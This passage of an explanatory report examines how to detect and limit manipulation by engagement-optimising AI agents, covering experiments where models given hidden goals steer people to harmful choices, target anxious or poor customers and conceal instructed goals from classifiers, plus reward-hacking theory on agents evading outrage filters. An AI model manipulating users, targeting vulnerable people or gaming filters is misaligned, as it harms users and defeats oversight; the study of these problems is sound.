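|---|---|---|---|
| Model's replies with a manipulative cue | – | 8.8% | 30.3% |
| Changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Strengthened their view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Gave money | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The model used manipulative cues more than three times as often when instructed to, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two versions. Both versions changed opinions and obtained signatures more often than the cards did, but the difference in donations could be due to chance.

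People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, so these appeals may have put them off. They were more likely to move towards it in conversations where the model maligned other groups or made the person doubt those around them. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

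The results in finance and health complicate the finding. In finance, where participants divided money between a safe fund and a risky one, 65 per cent changed sides after talking to the model instructed to manipulate, compared with 62 per cent for the model given only the hidden goal and 35 per cent for the cards. But the instructions did make people significantly more likely to strengthen their view. In health, 55, 41 and 46 per cent changed sides, so the instructions made a clear difference, and the model given only the hidden goal did no better than the cards. Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy studies, because they had validated their automated judge only there, so we cannot tell whether more frequent cues caused the extra persuasion in finance and health.

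The judge was right about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples, but only 57 per cent on a set chosen to include difficult ones. It also found many more cues when a language model played the participant, flagging 64.5 per cent of replies written under instructions to manipulate and 22.3 per cent of those written with the hidden goal alone. Both results are reasons for caution about benchmarks such as *CogManip* (2026), which tests for 15 manipulation strategies using simulated users and an AI judge. *CogManip* notes as a limitation that automated scoring may miss subtle or novel tactics.

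The measure of effect has a different weakness. It counts everyone who changed their mind, including those persuaded by a good argument. The experiment can therefore show that a model is persuasive, or that it uses manipulative cues, but not that the cues changed people's minds. Results also differed between countries, particularly between India and the other two, so a company could not assume that results from one country would hold in another.

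### Comparing users with a held-out group

A company can measure how optimisation affects people by withholding it from a random group of users. The newsletter's owner could send 1,000 randomly chosen subscribers issues picked by an editor who never sees the response figures, then compare their worry, sleep and spending with everyone else's after three months. If the groups differed by more than chance would explain, that would show the agent had caused the difference.

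If the agent's subscribers worried more than the editor's, that would not show that the agent had manipulated anyone. They might worry more because the agent told them about real risks that the editor left out. The owner would also have to measure something other than engagement. And if the agent's subscribers forward its most alarming issues to the editor's subscribers, the comparison will understate the difference between the two groups.

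Researchers can judge harm more easily when they know the right answer in advance. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 233 participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included a suspiciously cheap product that did not exist and one with a subscription that would exceed the buyer's budget.

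Participants rated the options, talked to an agent based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. A neutral agent tried to help. A manipulative agent had a hidden objective that gave it 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful one and none for the good one. A third agent had the same objective and a list of established psychological tactics.

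| | Neutral agent | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to a harmful option, purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Moved to a harmful option, emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Found the agent helpful, purchases | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Found the agent helpful, emotional problems | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, purchases | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
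| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, emotional problems | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 62.3 per cent for the hidden objective and 35.8 per cent for the neutral agent, but the gap is large either way. The list of tactics did not make the agent more harmful, and for purchases it seems to have made the agent easier to notice. As in DeepMind's policy studies, the hidden goal accounted for most of the effect, so a classifier built to detect well-known tactics may be detecting the wrong thing.

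More than a quarter of the purchase decisions shifted to a harmful option even after honest help from the neutral agent. Without that agent for comparison, we might have blamed manipulation for all of the harmful choices.

The choices were hypothetical. Sabour and colleagues rightly excluded people with mental or physical health conditions to protect them, so the experiment cannot show how such agents affect the people who may be most at risk. Live systems also don't usually come with a list of which choices are good and which are harmful.

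### Asking users afterwards

Most people who talked to the manipulative agents found them helpful, so a satisfaction survey at the end of a conversation would have missed much of the harm. A company could survey users a month later, when they have had time to discover the consequences. It could ask whether they regret the time or money they spent, then test for reflective endorsement by explaining how the agent had influenced them and asking whether they approve.

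*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes a similar test. Participants rated a chatbot's advice, learned that the chatbot had been pursuing a harmful hidden goal, and rated the advice again. But they gave both ratings in a single session, before they could have acted on the advice and seen how it turned out.

Regret on its own is weak evidence of manipulation, because people also regret staying up late with a good thriller. The company can check whether the agent caused extra regret by asking the held-out group the same questions. Low regret does not rule out manipulation, because the agent may have changed what the person approves of.

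Surveys also miss some of the people affected. If the agent has frightened 200 of the newsletter's 10,000 subscribers and a tenth of all subscribers reply, about 20 of the 1,000 replies will come from frightened readers, or perhaps fewer if the worst affected have already unsubscribed.

### Telling users about the tactic

A disclosure test tells users about a tactic while the system is still using it and measures whether the tactic still works. In the DISARM experiment, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money, and it tried to steer them towards a harmful belief. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of them saw a warning that it could be manipulative. From then on, this group also saw labels naming its tactics and could open an explanation of each tactic and the hidden goal it served. They moved 78 per cent less towards the chatbot's position than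 the other participants did.

This suggests that most of the influence depended on people not recognising it. But the warning might have made them distrust good advice too, and no group in the experiment received the same warning about an honest chatbot. The newsletter's owner could make that comparison by adding a note to both the sleep and headache articles saying that the agent chose this version because it brought more readers back. If the note reduced return visits only after the headache article, readers would probably be objecting to the tactic rather than to the testing.

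A tactic that keeps working after disclosure, such as a guilt trip when someone says goodbye, may still be manipulative on the pressure view. The test also requires someone to know the tactic already, so it can't be used to discover unknown tactics.

### Looking for harm in a small group

All these comparisons can fail if they rely on averages. Suppose the newsletter agent raises worry by 30 points on a 100-point scale, but only among 2 per cent of readers. The average rises by 0.6 points. If individual scores typically vary by about 20 points, detecting that rise reliably would require nearly 18,000 readers per group under the sample-size rule from Kohavi and colleagues, but the newsletter has only 10,000 subscribers in total.

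A company that knew which readers were vulnerable could compare them separately and would need fewer than ten in each group. It could also check whether vulnerable readers account for most of the agent's gain in visits, which would be a warning sign even if nobody had measured worry. But an agent could use a list of subscribers with health anxiety to target them, so the company would have to keep the list from the agent.

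It could avoid the list by counting how many readers are extremely worried. If 1 per cent of the held-out group and 3 per cent of the agent's readers score above a high threshold, about 800 people per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The company would have to choose the threshold beforehand, since trying many would make a false positive more likely.

Outsiders can test a chatbot for targeting by sending it matched messages. Jiang and colleagues paired each message from a vulnerable customer with one that differed in a single sentence, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." They sent both messages to the model with and without a sales goal and calculated

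targeting = (rise in exploitation for the vulnerable customer) − (rise for the other customer).

The second term is necessary because a chatbot can exploit any situation, including one where the customer isn't vulnerable. For example, it might tell a rich customer that he can easily afford the upgrade. Subtracting the rise in exploitation seen in such cases leaves the extra exploitation caused by the vulnerability.

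Across nine open-source models, the sales goal increased exploitation by 6.7 percentage points more for anxious customers than for calm ones, and by 10.4 points more for customers short of money than for those with plenty. Customers who said they understood little were slightly less likely to be exploited than those who claimed some knowledge. Twelve of the 15 models targeted distress or financial strain. GPT-5.4-mini targeted customers with plenty of money more than those short of it, and in one case advised a customer who was short of money not to buy the seat selection it was supposed to sell.

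An outsider usually cannot switch off a real company's sales goal, but can still compare the replies to matched messages. A user could ask the same question in two new chats and mention money trouble in only one. A single pair would prove little, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. Reliably detecting a rise in exploitation from 15 to 25 per cent of replies would take about 256 chats of each kind, which would be tedious to run by hand but could easily be scripted. Any difference would still need interpretation, since a good adviser also treats a customer differently when money is tight.

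### Changing what the agent can gain

A company can test what its agent is aiming at by changing what the agent is rewarded for. The newsletter's owner could stop rewarding the agent for return visits that follow an alarming ending, then let it keep learning. An agent that had used alarm to get visits would gradually drop those endings, but one that had copied a style common in its training text would have no particular reason to.

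The owner could then restore the original score but forbid alarming endings. If the agent moved the alarm to the subject line and readers stayed as worried as before, that would be good evidence that the agent relied on their worry and not just on particular wording. If it switched to practical tips instead, worry was probably only one of several ways it could get visits.

None of the experiments on commercial systems described so far included this test. It is slow because the agent needs enough new results to detect the change. It can also miss a manipulative agent, because a model that is no longer being trained will keep using the same tactic whatever it would now gain from it. To test such a model, the owner would have to retrain it, preferably on simulated readers, but these, as noted earlier, do not respond as real readers do.

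Jiang and colleagues changed the goal instead of the reward. They recorded which option each model recommended when it had no sales goal, then gave it the goal of selling the other option. Among the open-source models, the share of replies that pushed this other option rose from 14 to 54 per cent. Only the instructions had changed, so they must have caused the rise.

### Automated accounts

Outsiders cannot create a held-out group on someone else's platform. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) write in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* that experiments run by platforms give the strongest evidence about cause and effect, but are rare and happen only if the platform agrees. The researchers used automated accounts instead.

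The researchers ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days, starting at the American election in November 2024. GPT-4o controlled each account, playing one of 14 characters who each had a fixed age, home, education and political outlook. It read posts and chose whether to like them, follow their authors, read the replies or move on. Every account visited both the ranked feed and the chronological one, and together they recorded more than 200,000 views of posts.

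On average, toxic posts made up about 5.4 per cent of the ranked feed, compared with about 3.9 per cent of the chronological one, an increase of 39 per cent. Posts that set groups against each other were 32 per cent more common in the ranked feed. Left-leaning characters saw 80 per cent more toxic posts in the ranked feed, while right-leaning characters saw no clear change.

Morosini and colleagues also varied the apparent age, gender or location of some accounts with the same character. This is hard to do with human volunteers, because a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old differ in behaviour as well as profile. Averaged over all characters, the changes had little effect. But 26 of the 252 separate effects were statistically significant, about twice as many as chance would produce, and some went in opposite directions for different characters. The researchers treat these individual results as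 exploratory, but broader tests also indicated that the effects varied between characters.

An auditor could use the same method to check whether the newsletter targets anxious readers. One set of accounts would open every article about frightening symptoms, and another would open only recipes. If the first set began to receive the same articles as the second but with more alarming endings, the auditor would have evidence of personalisation that no single subscriber could see.

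Because the audit of X used automated accounts, it shows what the feed delivered but not how the posts made people feel, which the earlier Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues could ask its participants. The accounts were new, the month was unusually political, and GPT-4o's choices may have led the feed to show different posts than a human's would have. The two feeds also draw on different pools of posts, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the ranking. The researchers had to imitate human browsing because a platform that recognised the accounts could suspend them.

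### Which criterion each test bears on

None of these tests covers all four criteria for manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Incentive is the hardest to establish from outside, because it depends on what the training rewards. A held-out group gives indirect evidence of incentive by showing how much a system can influence people. As Carroll and colleagues point out, a system that can influence people easily will often have an incentive to do so, because its reward usually depends on what they do.

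| Test | Who can run it | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for wording | Anyone with the messages | Harm, if an attempt to bypass someone's reason counts as harm in itself; weak evidence of intent |
| Held-out group | The operator | Harm; indirectly, incentive |
| Delayed survey | The operator, or an outsider with volunteers | Harm, as users judge it |
| Disclosure | The operator, or an outsider who knows the tactic | Covertness |
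| Gains or harm among vulnerable users | The operator | Harm; indirectly, incentive |
| Matched messages | An outsider or a persistent user | Targeting, which is some evidence of intent |
| Changed rewards or goals | The operator | Intent and incentive |
| Automated accounts | An outsider | Hidden personalisation, which is part of covertness; possible harm |

Akbulut and colleagues hold that trying to bypass someone's reason is harmful in itself, even if the attempt fails. Someone who rejects this view would need to show that the wording affected people before counting a classifier's result as evidence of harm.

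Outsiders can learn quite a lot about a system without the operator's help, but they have trouble finding out why it behaves as it does. Jiang and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell, from the conversation alone, whether a pushy reply came from the company's instructions or from the model's own tendencies. When the instructions also told the model to hide its goal, classifiers trained on openly pushy replies ranked an instructed reply above a spontaneous one only 53 to 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Two people who tried the same task on 50 replies were right 56 and 66 per cent of the time. Training on several styles of concealment raised the classifier's figure to 84 per cent for models it had not seen, but reading the company's instructions would be the simplest way to find out.

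## What banning outrage or addiction as a target can guarantee

If a company finds in tests that its agent succeeds by upsetting people, it will probably want to ban the tactic. But "our agent does not optimise for outrage" could refer to at least four different rules, and some of them would hardly change what people see.

### Four rules against outrage

Suppose an animal shelter uses an agent to write and choose its social media posts, and the agent's score is the engagement each post gets. The director thinks too many of the posts are furious attacks on neglectful owners. She could do any of the following:

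- stop rewarding outrage, so that angry reactions no longer add to the agent's score
- stop using outrage as an input, so that the agent no longer sees angry reactions or any rating of how outrageous a post is
- cap measured outrage, by having a classifier rate each draft from 0 to 10 and blocking any draft above 3
- forbid certain actions, such as naming a private person or publishing more than one post a day.

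| Rule | What it guarantees | What must also be true for it to reduce outrage |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for outrage | Angry reactions earn the agent nothing | Outrage does not raise anything else that earns points |
| Outrage not an input | The agent cannot respond to those particular data | Nothing else the agent sees carries the same information |
| Cap on measured outrage | No published post has a score above the cap | The classifier recognises outrage, even in posts that evolved to get past it |
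| Forbidden actions | Those actions never happen, if software outside the agent blocks them | The agent has no other way to cause the same outrage |

Not rewarding an agent for anger is a weak protection, because angry people also comment, share and come back, and the agent is still rewarded for that engagement. Withholding data about anger can make the problem worse, because the agent then cannot learn to avoid causing it. The newsletter agent, for example, had no data about fear but still learned to frighten readers.

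Forbidding an action gives the firmest guarantee. If the publishing software blocks a second post on the same day, the limit holds whatever the agent has learned. But the limit has no effect on what the first post says.

### The next-best tactic

The shelter's agent has three drafts about the same dog. The first attacks his former owner and has a predicted engagement score of 9. The second tells readers that they scrolled past him yesterday and that he is still waiting, and its predicted score is 8. The third explains how to adopt him and has a predicted score of 6.

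With no rules, the agent publishes the attack. If the director blocks outrageous posts, it publishes the guilt-laden one instead. The useful post still ranks last, because the ban removed one option without changing how posts are scored.

If she only stops rewarding angry reactions, the result depends on how many of the attack's 9 points came from them. If they contributed 2 points, the attack falls to 7 and the guilt-laden post wins. If they contributed half a point, the attack still wins with 8.5.

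The director would probably think blocking outrage had worked, because her outrage figures would fall to zero and engagement would fall by only a ninth. She would have to measure guilt as well to see that it had replaced outrage.

Banning guilt too would get the useful post published, but it would lower the score by another 2 points. With more drafts to choose from, the agent might also find one that scores 7 by making readers envious. She could instead add a bonus of more than 3 points for usefulness, which would put the adoption post ahead of all of these. She would then need a way to measure usefulness, and the agent would start looking for posts that score well on that measure, whether or not they are useful.

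### Six posts in a thousand

A cap also depends on how the classifier's mistakes combine with the agent's choices. Suppose the agent writes 1,000 drafts, 300 of them outrageous, and the classifier misses 2 per cent of those 300, letting six through. If it blocks none of the other 700, 706 drafts remain, and fewer than 1 per cent of them are outrageous.

The agent publishes the most engaging drafts first. If those are the six outrageous drafts that remain, the shelter's followers will see only outrageous posts for the next six days, even though the filter removed 98 per cent of the outrageous drafts. If the agent picked at random, it would publish an outrageous draft about once in 118 attempts.

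Even if the filter missed only one outrageous draft in a thousand, and its mistakes were independent, there would still be a 26 per cent chance that at least one of the 300 got through. Writing fewer drafts can help more than improving the filter. With ten drafts, three of them outrageous, there would be about a 6 per cent chance that the original filter let at least one through.

These figures assume that the agent does not learn from what gets past the filter. If it does, it will write more drafts like the six, perhaps using sarcasm or insinuating questions that the classifier does not recognise. When Williams and colleagues filtered a chatbot's training conversations, the chatbot similarly moved from lying about bookings to talking users out of them.

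The director should therefore check the filter on the posts that the agent publishes. The error rate across all drafts can be very low even when nearly all the published posts should have been blocked. She should also decide in advance what happens if the classifier breaks down. The guide-writing agent described by Hernandez and colleagues stops if its scan for topics returns too little data, because a substitute search once produced a briefing that looked authoritative but missed an important topic. Similarly, the director's agent could publish nothing until its outrage filter works again.

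### What the theory of proxies proves

The shelter's guilt-laden post is an example of a general result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a designer who cares about several things and a system whose objective includes only some of them. These things compete for limited resources, so the system cannot increase all of them forever.

One of their examples is a recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four. The model represents users' limited attention by capping the sum of the four numbers' squares at 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and quality. The table follows such a system from an invented starting point, assuming that none of the four can fall below zero.

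| Stage | Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The objective rises throughout, while the true value rises at first and then falls below where it started. As the objective gains its last 0.14 points, the true value falls by nearly 2 points.

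Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general claims about objectives that are continuous and always increase when something they mention increases:

- If the optimisation settles down, everything the objective leaves out ends at its lowest possible level.
- Write U(s) for the true value of a state of the world s, and C(s) ≤ 0 for the limit on resources. Suppose that for every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Then optimisation will eventually take the true value below any level you name, provided that something left out of the objective can fall far enough. If the set is not compact for some u, this guarantee fails.

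A ban on outrage adds one item to the objective. The objective still omits readers' sleep, guilt and time with friends, so the theorem still applies if these compete with engagement. But the theorem describes what happens eventually. A company that stopped optimising at the best point in the table would have improved matters, and a newsletter with 10,000 subscribers may never have enough data to optimise past that point.

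Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it would be safe to optimise a proxy however far the system goes. A policy is a complete way of behaving, and J₁ and J₂ are the average totals it earns under the true reward and the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

This means the proxy ranks a worse policy above a better one, as it does with the guilt-laden post and the adoption post. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can use any policy, including random mixtures of actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal.

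This condition is much harder to meet when an agent can alternate between options at random. Suppose three newsletters are worth 0, 1 and 4 points to a reader and get 0, 1 and 2 clicks. Ranking them by clicks gives the correct order. But an agent could send the best newsletter 45 per cent of the time and the worst one otherwise. That mixture is worth 1.8 points on average but gets only 0.9 clicks, so it ranks below the middle newsletter, which is worth 1 point and gets 1 click. Bandit algorithms routinely mix variants in this way.

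When the system has a finite list of policies to choose from, however, and at least two of them behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that prefers some policies to others without merely copying the true ranking. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe because this never ranks a worse job above a better one, whereas rewarding it for the attic alone ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

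They conclude that designers must prevent hacking by restricting what the system can do or how hard it optimises, unless they stop relying on reward altogether. A ban on outrage does restrict the options, so it is the right sort of remedy, but it must remove every pair that the metric ranks wrongly. An editor could check all the pairs if the agent chose among 12 finished articles, but not if it could write anything.

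Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. A hackable proxy may never cause trouble, and they say that engineers have usually managed to avoid reward hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a more forgiving definition from Laidlaw and colleagues (2024). It starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some trusted policy. Such a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the trusted one.

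A company could test something close to this. If the trusted policy is a newsletter written by an editor, the company can compare the newsletter's readers with the agent's, as in the held-out group described earlier. An agent that occasionally guilt-tripped readers could still pass if its other articles helped them enough.

Rewarding return visits is particularly dangerous because they are mostly a means to something else. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a system can stay at an intermediate goal or move on to a final one. The final goal gives far more reward, but reaching it commits the system to a long period without any. Even a small reward for the intermediate goal can make it best to stay there forever. Similarly, a subscriber who gets a proper answer about her headaches may not need the newsletter again for weeks, so an agent that gets a small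 reward for each visit may collect more reward overall by never fully answering her.

### Facebook's angry reaction

Facebook rewarded anger for several years before it stopped. In *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a Washington Post investigation based on internal documents, Merrill and Oremus (2021) trace how much weight Facebook gave an emoji reaction when deciding which posts to show.

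| Date | Angry reaction, in likes | Other emoji reactions, in likes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | "Love" and "sad" raised to 2 |

Facebook wanted people to post and talk more, and thought a reaction showed a stronger impression than a like. But users also clicked the angry face to show that they disliked something. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, once encouraged this, although it made Facebook show similar posts more often. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, abuse and low-quality news.

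Facebook's 2018 change to promote what it called "meaningful social interactions" shows how a platform can reward outrage without making it a target. The change gave more weight to comments and replies, and its stated purpose was to encourage conversation between friends and family. But people who argue also write a lot of comments, so the change rewarded arguments too. According to Merrill and Oremus, the Wall Street Journal found that the change gave people a further incentive to write divisive political posts. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report that articles on abortion, religion and guns had risen after the change.

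When Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before. This is encouraging, because the trade-off that employees had argued about for years seems not to have existed.

Angry reactions were rare, at 429 million a week compared with 63 billion likes. Even at one and a half times the value of a like, they contributed about 1 per cent as many points as likes did. Removing those points would mainly affect the few posts that drew unusual anger, so it is not surprising that total activity stayed the same. This result does not show that a platform could remove all outrage without reducing activity.

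Angry people could also still raise a post's score by replying to it, since a reply was at one time worth up to 30 likes. At the highest weights, a post with ten angry reactions and five furious replies would have scored 50 + 150 = 200 points. Without the angry reactions, it would still have scored 150.

Facebook also tried to push harmful posts down by halving their scores. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and a few reached a billion. Half a billion was still enough to put a post at the top of the feed. Removing the post would have worked, but halving its score doesn't limit how high that score can be unless scores are capped.

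Some employees objected to treating anger as a problem. One pointed out that posts which make people angry might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. A cap on outrage applies whether or not the outrage is justified, so a platform that enforces one strictly will also hide some news that ought to make people angry.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested something closer to a cap. They recruited 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign and gave them a browser extension that rearranged their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and counted it as hostile if it had at least four.

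The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added hostile posts for others, while two control groups kept their ordinary feeds. Participants rated their feelings from 0 to 100 in short surveys within the feed, and rated their feelings about the other party again afterwards. The table shows the differences from the control groups.

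| Rating | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, within the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, within the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, within the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The changes in warmth are small, but the researchers estimate that American society would normally take about three years to shift this much. The effects on emotion had disappeared by the final survey. Nearly three-quarters of participants said they noticed no change in their experience, so their answers were probably not just attempts to please the researchers.

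Here, a ban on one kind of content changed how people felt, and guilt or fear did not obviously replace it. But the estimates are imprecise. One group saw 91 per cent fewer hostile posts and the other saw only 23 per cent more, yet the effects were about the same size. The true effect of the reduction on final warmth could be anywhere from almost zero to about 4 points.

Accounts differ on whether showing people fewer hostile posts reduced engagement. In the preprint, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) found no significant effect on visits, time spent, likes or reposts. ScienceBlog, describing the published version, reports that people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts in total, though they responded at slightly higher rates to what they saw. Both accounts are compatible with a small loss of time, which an experiment of this size could easily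 fail to detect. A platform with millions of users would detect it, and an agent rewarded for time spent would have a reason to work around the rule.

The experiment could not test whether an agent would do so. The extension rearranged posts that X's algorithm had already chosen, and nothing about 1,256 unusual feeds pushed the algorithm or the posts' writers to adapt. If X had applied the same rule to everyone for a year, some writers would have learned to express hostility while showing only three of the eight features.

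### Why addiction is harder to cap

A classifier can rate a post for outrage before anyone sees it, but it cannot rate a message for addiction this way, because addiction is a pattern in one person's life over weeks or months. Each message may be unobjectionable on its own. By the time the pattern is visible, the agent has sent hundreds of messages, and it is hard to tell which ones contributed.

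Heavy use does not by itself show that a user is addicted, though it is the obvious thing to measure. A novelist may spend three hours a day working on a book with a chatbot and be delighted with it. Another user may spend 40 minutes a day with it, always at two in the morning, and have tried four times to stop. A daily limit of two hours would interrupt the novelist but not the other user. If few users were addicted, most alerts for heavy use would be false alarms, like the flags for rare manipulation described earlier.

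Signs of lost control would be more informative. The Reddit users studied by Shen and colleagues described failed attempts to cut down and conflicts with work or study. A company can observe a few such signs, such as users deleting and reinstalling the app or repeatedly exceeding a daily limit they set themselves. But once the company caps one of these figures, its agent can also lower it without helping users. For example, the agent could make the limit setting harder to find, so that fewer people set a limit and then exceed it.

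In August 2025, OpenAI said that it does not aim to hold people's attention. This is a promise about the target, like a decision not to reward outrage. If the company keeps time spent out of its training rewards, training does not directly reward longer conversations. It could still reward them indirectly, through anything that goes with long conversations, such as high ratings. In the same statement, OpenAI treats frequent returns as a sign of usefulness. A person who can't stop using ChatGPT also returns every day, so the promise does not protect him unless the company checks why he returns.

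### Asking people what they want

A ban on targeting outrage or addiction still lets a system optimise for engagement in any way the ban doesn't mention, so a company might do better to change the metric. It could rank content by users' answers to a question such as "Was this worth your time?" In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, ranking by stated preference produced a less angry feed, but it also removed much of the content from the other political side.

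People can also be wrong about what has helped them. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* describes an experiment comparing several ways of ranking a feed. Ranking by personalised engagement left participants with less accurate and more polarised beliefs than any of the alternatives did, yet they rated those feeds as more insightful. A company that ranked posts by ratings of insight instead of clicks might end up with much the same feed.

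Survey answers are scarce as well. If 1 per cent of the health newsletter's 10,000 subscribers answer a daily question, the agent gets 100 answers a day. To detect a rise from 60 to 65 per cent in the share who found an issue useful, it would need about 1,500 answers for each of two variants, by the sample-size rule from Kohavi and colleagues, so one test would take about a month. In contrast, the agent learns every day whether each of the 10,000 subscribers opened the email.

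Companies can work around the shortage by training a model to predict what people would have answered. The agent then optimises the prediction, and it will find texts that the model wrongly predicts people will value. Learning slowly from real answers is therefore safer, but it delays the discovery of better articles.

A user's stated goal may be a better standard than a rating. A subscriber who signs up to sleep better can report after a month whether she does. An article that leaves her worried about waking at three in the morning would probably count against the agent, however insightful she found it. But many other things affect sleep, so the company would need a held-out group to tell what the agent contributed. Some users also have no goal beyond passing the time, and others have bad goals, such as staying angry with a sister.

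### Limits on messages, time and tests

A limit on how many messages an agent can send restricts its influence without anyone having to judge what kind of influence it is. If the newsletter goes out weekly, a subscriber gets four or five alarming endings a month instead of 30. The limit is clear and easy to enforce. But it also gives the agent a reason to make each message more engaging, so the weekly issue might be more alarming than any of the daily ones.

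Time limits work best when the user sets them. In the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the impulsive self keeps watching without considering whether to stop. A pause after every ten videos gives the reflective self a chance to decide. A compulsory limit would protect people who ignore the pause, but it would also interrupt a novelist in the middle of a chapter. Users could also switch to a service without a limit.

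A company can also limit how fast its agent learns, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a mathematical reason for doing so. They show that a person who keeps revising a system's objective can guarantee improvement if the objective always includes the things that currently matter most to her, the system changes the world only a little between her reviews, and it does no damage that gains nothing for its objective. If the system might do such pointless damage, the best guarantee available is to switch it off immediately.

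In the earlier table, the designer should let the system raise revenue and quality from 1 to 5, and then change the objective. If she reviews it at every step, she will see when diversity and well-being start to matter more. If the system moves from 1 to 7 between two reviews, she will find a true value of 16, the same as before, and may conclude that little has happened.

For the newsletter, a limit might allow one test a week and require an editor to review the results every month. She would then have about four lessons to consider at a time. But the agent would learn about sleep and supplements as slowly as it learns about fear. The company would also learn less about harm, since an A/B test made it possible to measure what the alarming ending did to readers.

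A limit on live tests is easy to evade, perhaps unintentionally. An agent with a reward model can score a thousand drafts in private and send only the one that scores highest, which doesn't count as a live test. The number of drafts it compares matters as much as the number it sends, so the limit would have to cover both. The company would also have to decide whether the agent may learn from old results, since Robertson and colleagues found a pattern in negative headlines by combining experiments that Upworthy had already run.

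### Approving the lessons and fixing the facts

If an agent writes down its lessons, a person can approve each one before it takes effect. But in the guide-writing agent, an automatic analysis updates the rules twice a week, and they apply unless the operator overrules them.

In five months, the agent reported four findings about what raised engagement, so requiring approval first would have taken very little work. Hernandez and colleagues also describe a later version of the system in which the operator spent roughly ten minutes on each guide, including both approvals of the text.

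The person approving a rule can still fail to foresee its effects. The agent's rule that a post must open with the reader or the tool, never the author, is harmless in a software guide, but in a health newsletter it could produce "Have you checked your pulse today?" An editor would judge the rule better by comparing several texts written under it with the ones they replaced.

This kind of approval is impossible if training has put the lesson into the model's parameters, because the company can then only approve or reject a whole version of the model. OpenAI, for example, has promised to let behavioural problems block a release even if the A/B tests look good. That depends on someone noticing the problem, and on managers giving a tester's doubts more weight than favourable figures.

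The last safeguard is meant to let engagement influence a guide's topic and tone but not its factual claims about software. The guide-writing system uses videos and forum discussions to find out what people want to read about and how they talk about it, but every factual claim must come from official documentation. If the system cannot verify a link, it publishes a visible placeholder instead. Hernandez and colleagues did not measure how often the published guides contained errors, so the effect of this safeguard is untested.

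The separation would stop a model from inventing a high death toll to attract more readers, but it would not have prevented the newsletter's alarming ending. Some headaches are the first sign of something serious, as a medical reference would confirm. The agent misled readers by ending on this true statement and leaving out the advice to see a doctor.

The newsletter's owner could deal with the omission by requiring every article about a symptom to include fixed sentences on how common the serious causes are and when to see a doctor. The agent could vary only the rest, and software can check that the sentences are there. The agent could still put them in the middle of the article, where fewer people read them, so the owner would have to set their position too. Each such rule protects readers a little more and leaves the agent with less to optimise. If the owner also set the last line, the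 agent could no longer use it to bring readers back, but it could still try using the subject line for that.

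## How law draws the line

The newsletter's owner could adopt any of these safeguards voluntarily, but several laws already limit what an engagement-optimising agent may do to its audience. Each law sets out what a regulator or claimant has to prove, without settling what manipulation is in general. The case against the alarming headache ending is stronger or weaker depending on whether they have to prove an intention, an effect on people, a feature of the design or a failure to assess risk.

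### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, in application since February 2025, bans an AI system only if it meets four conditions at once:

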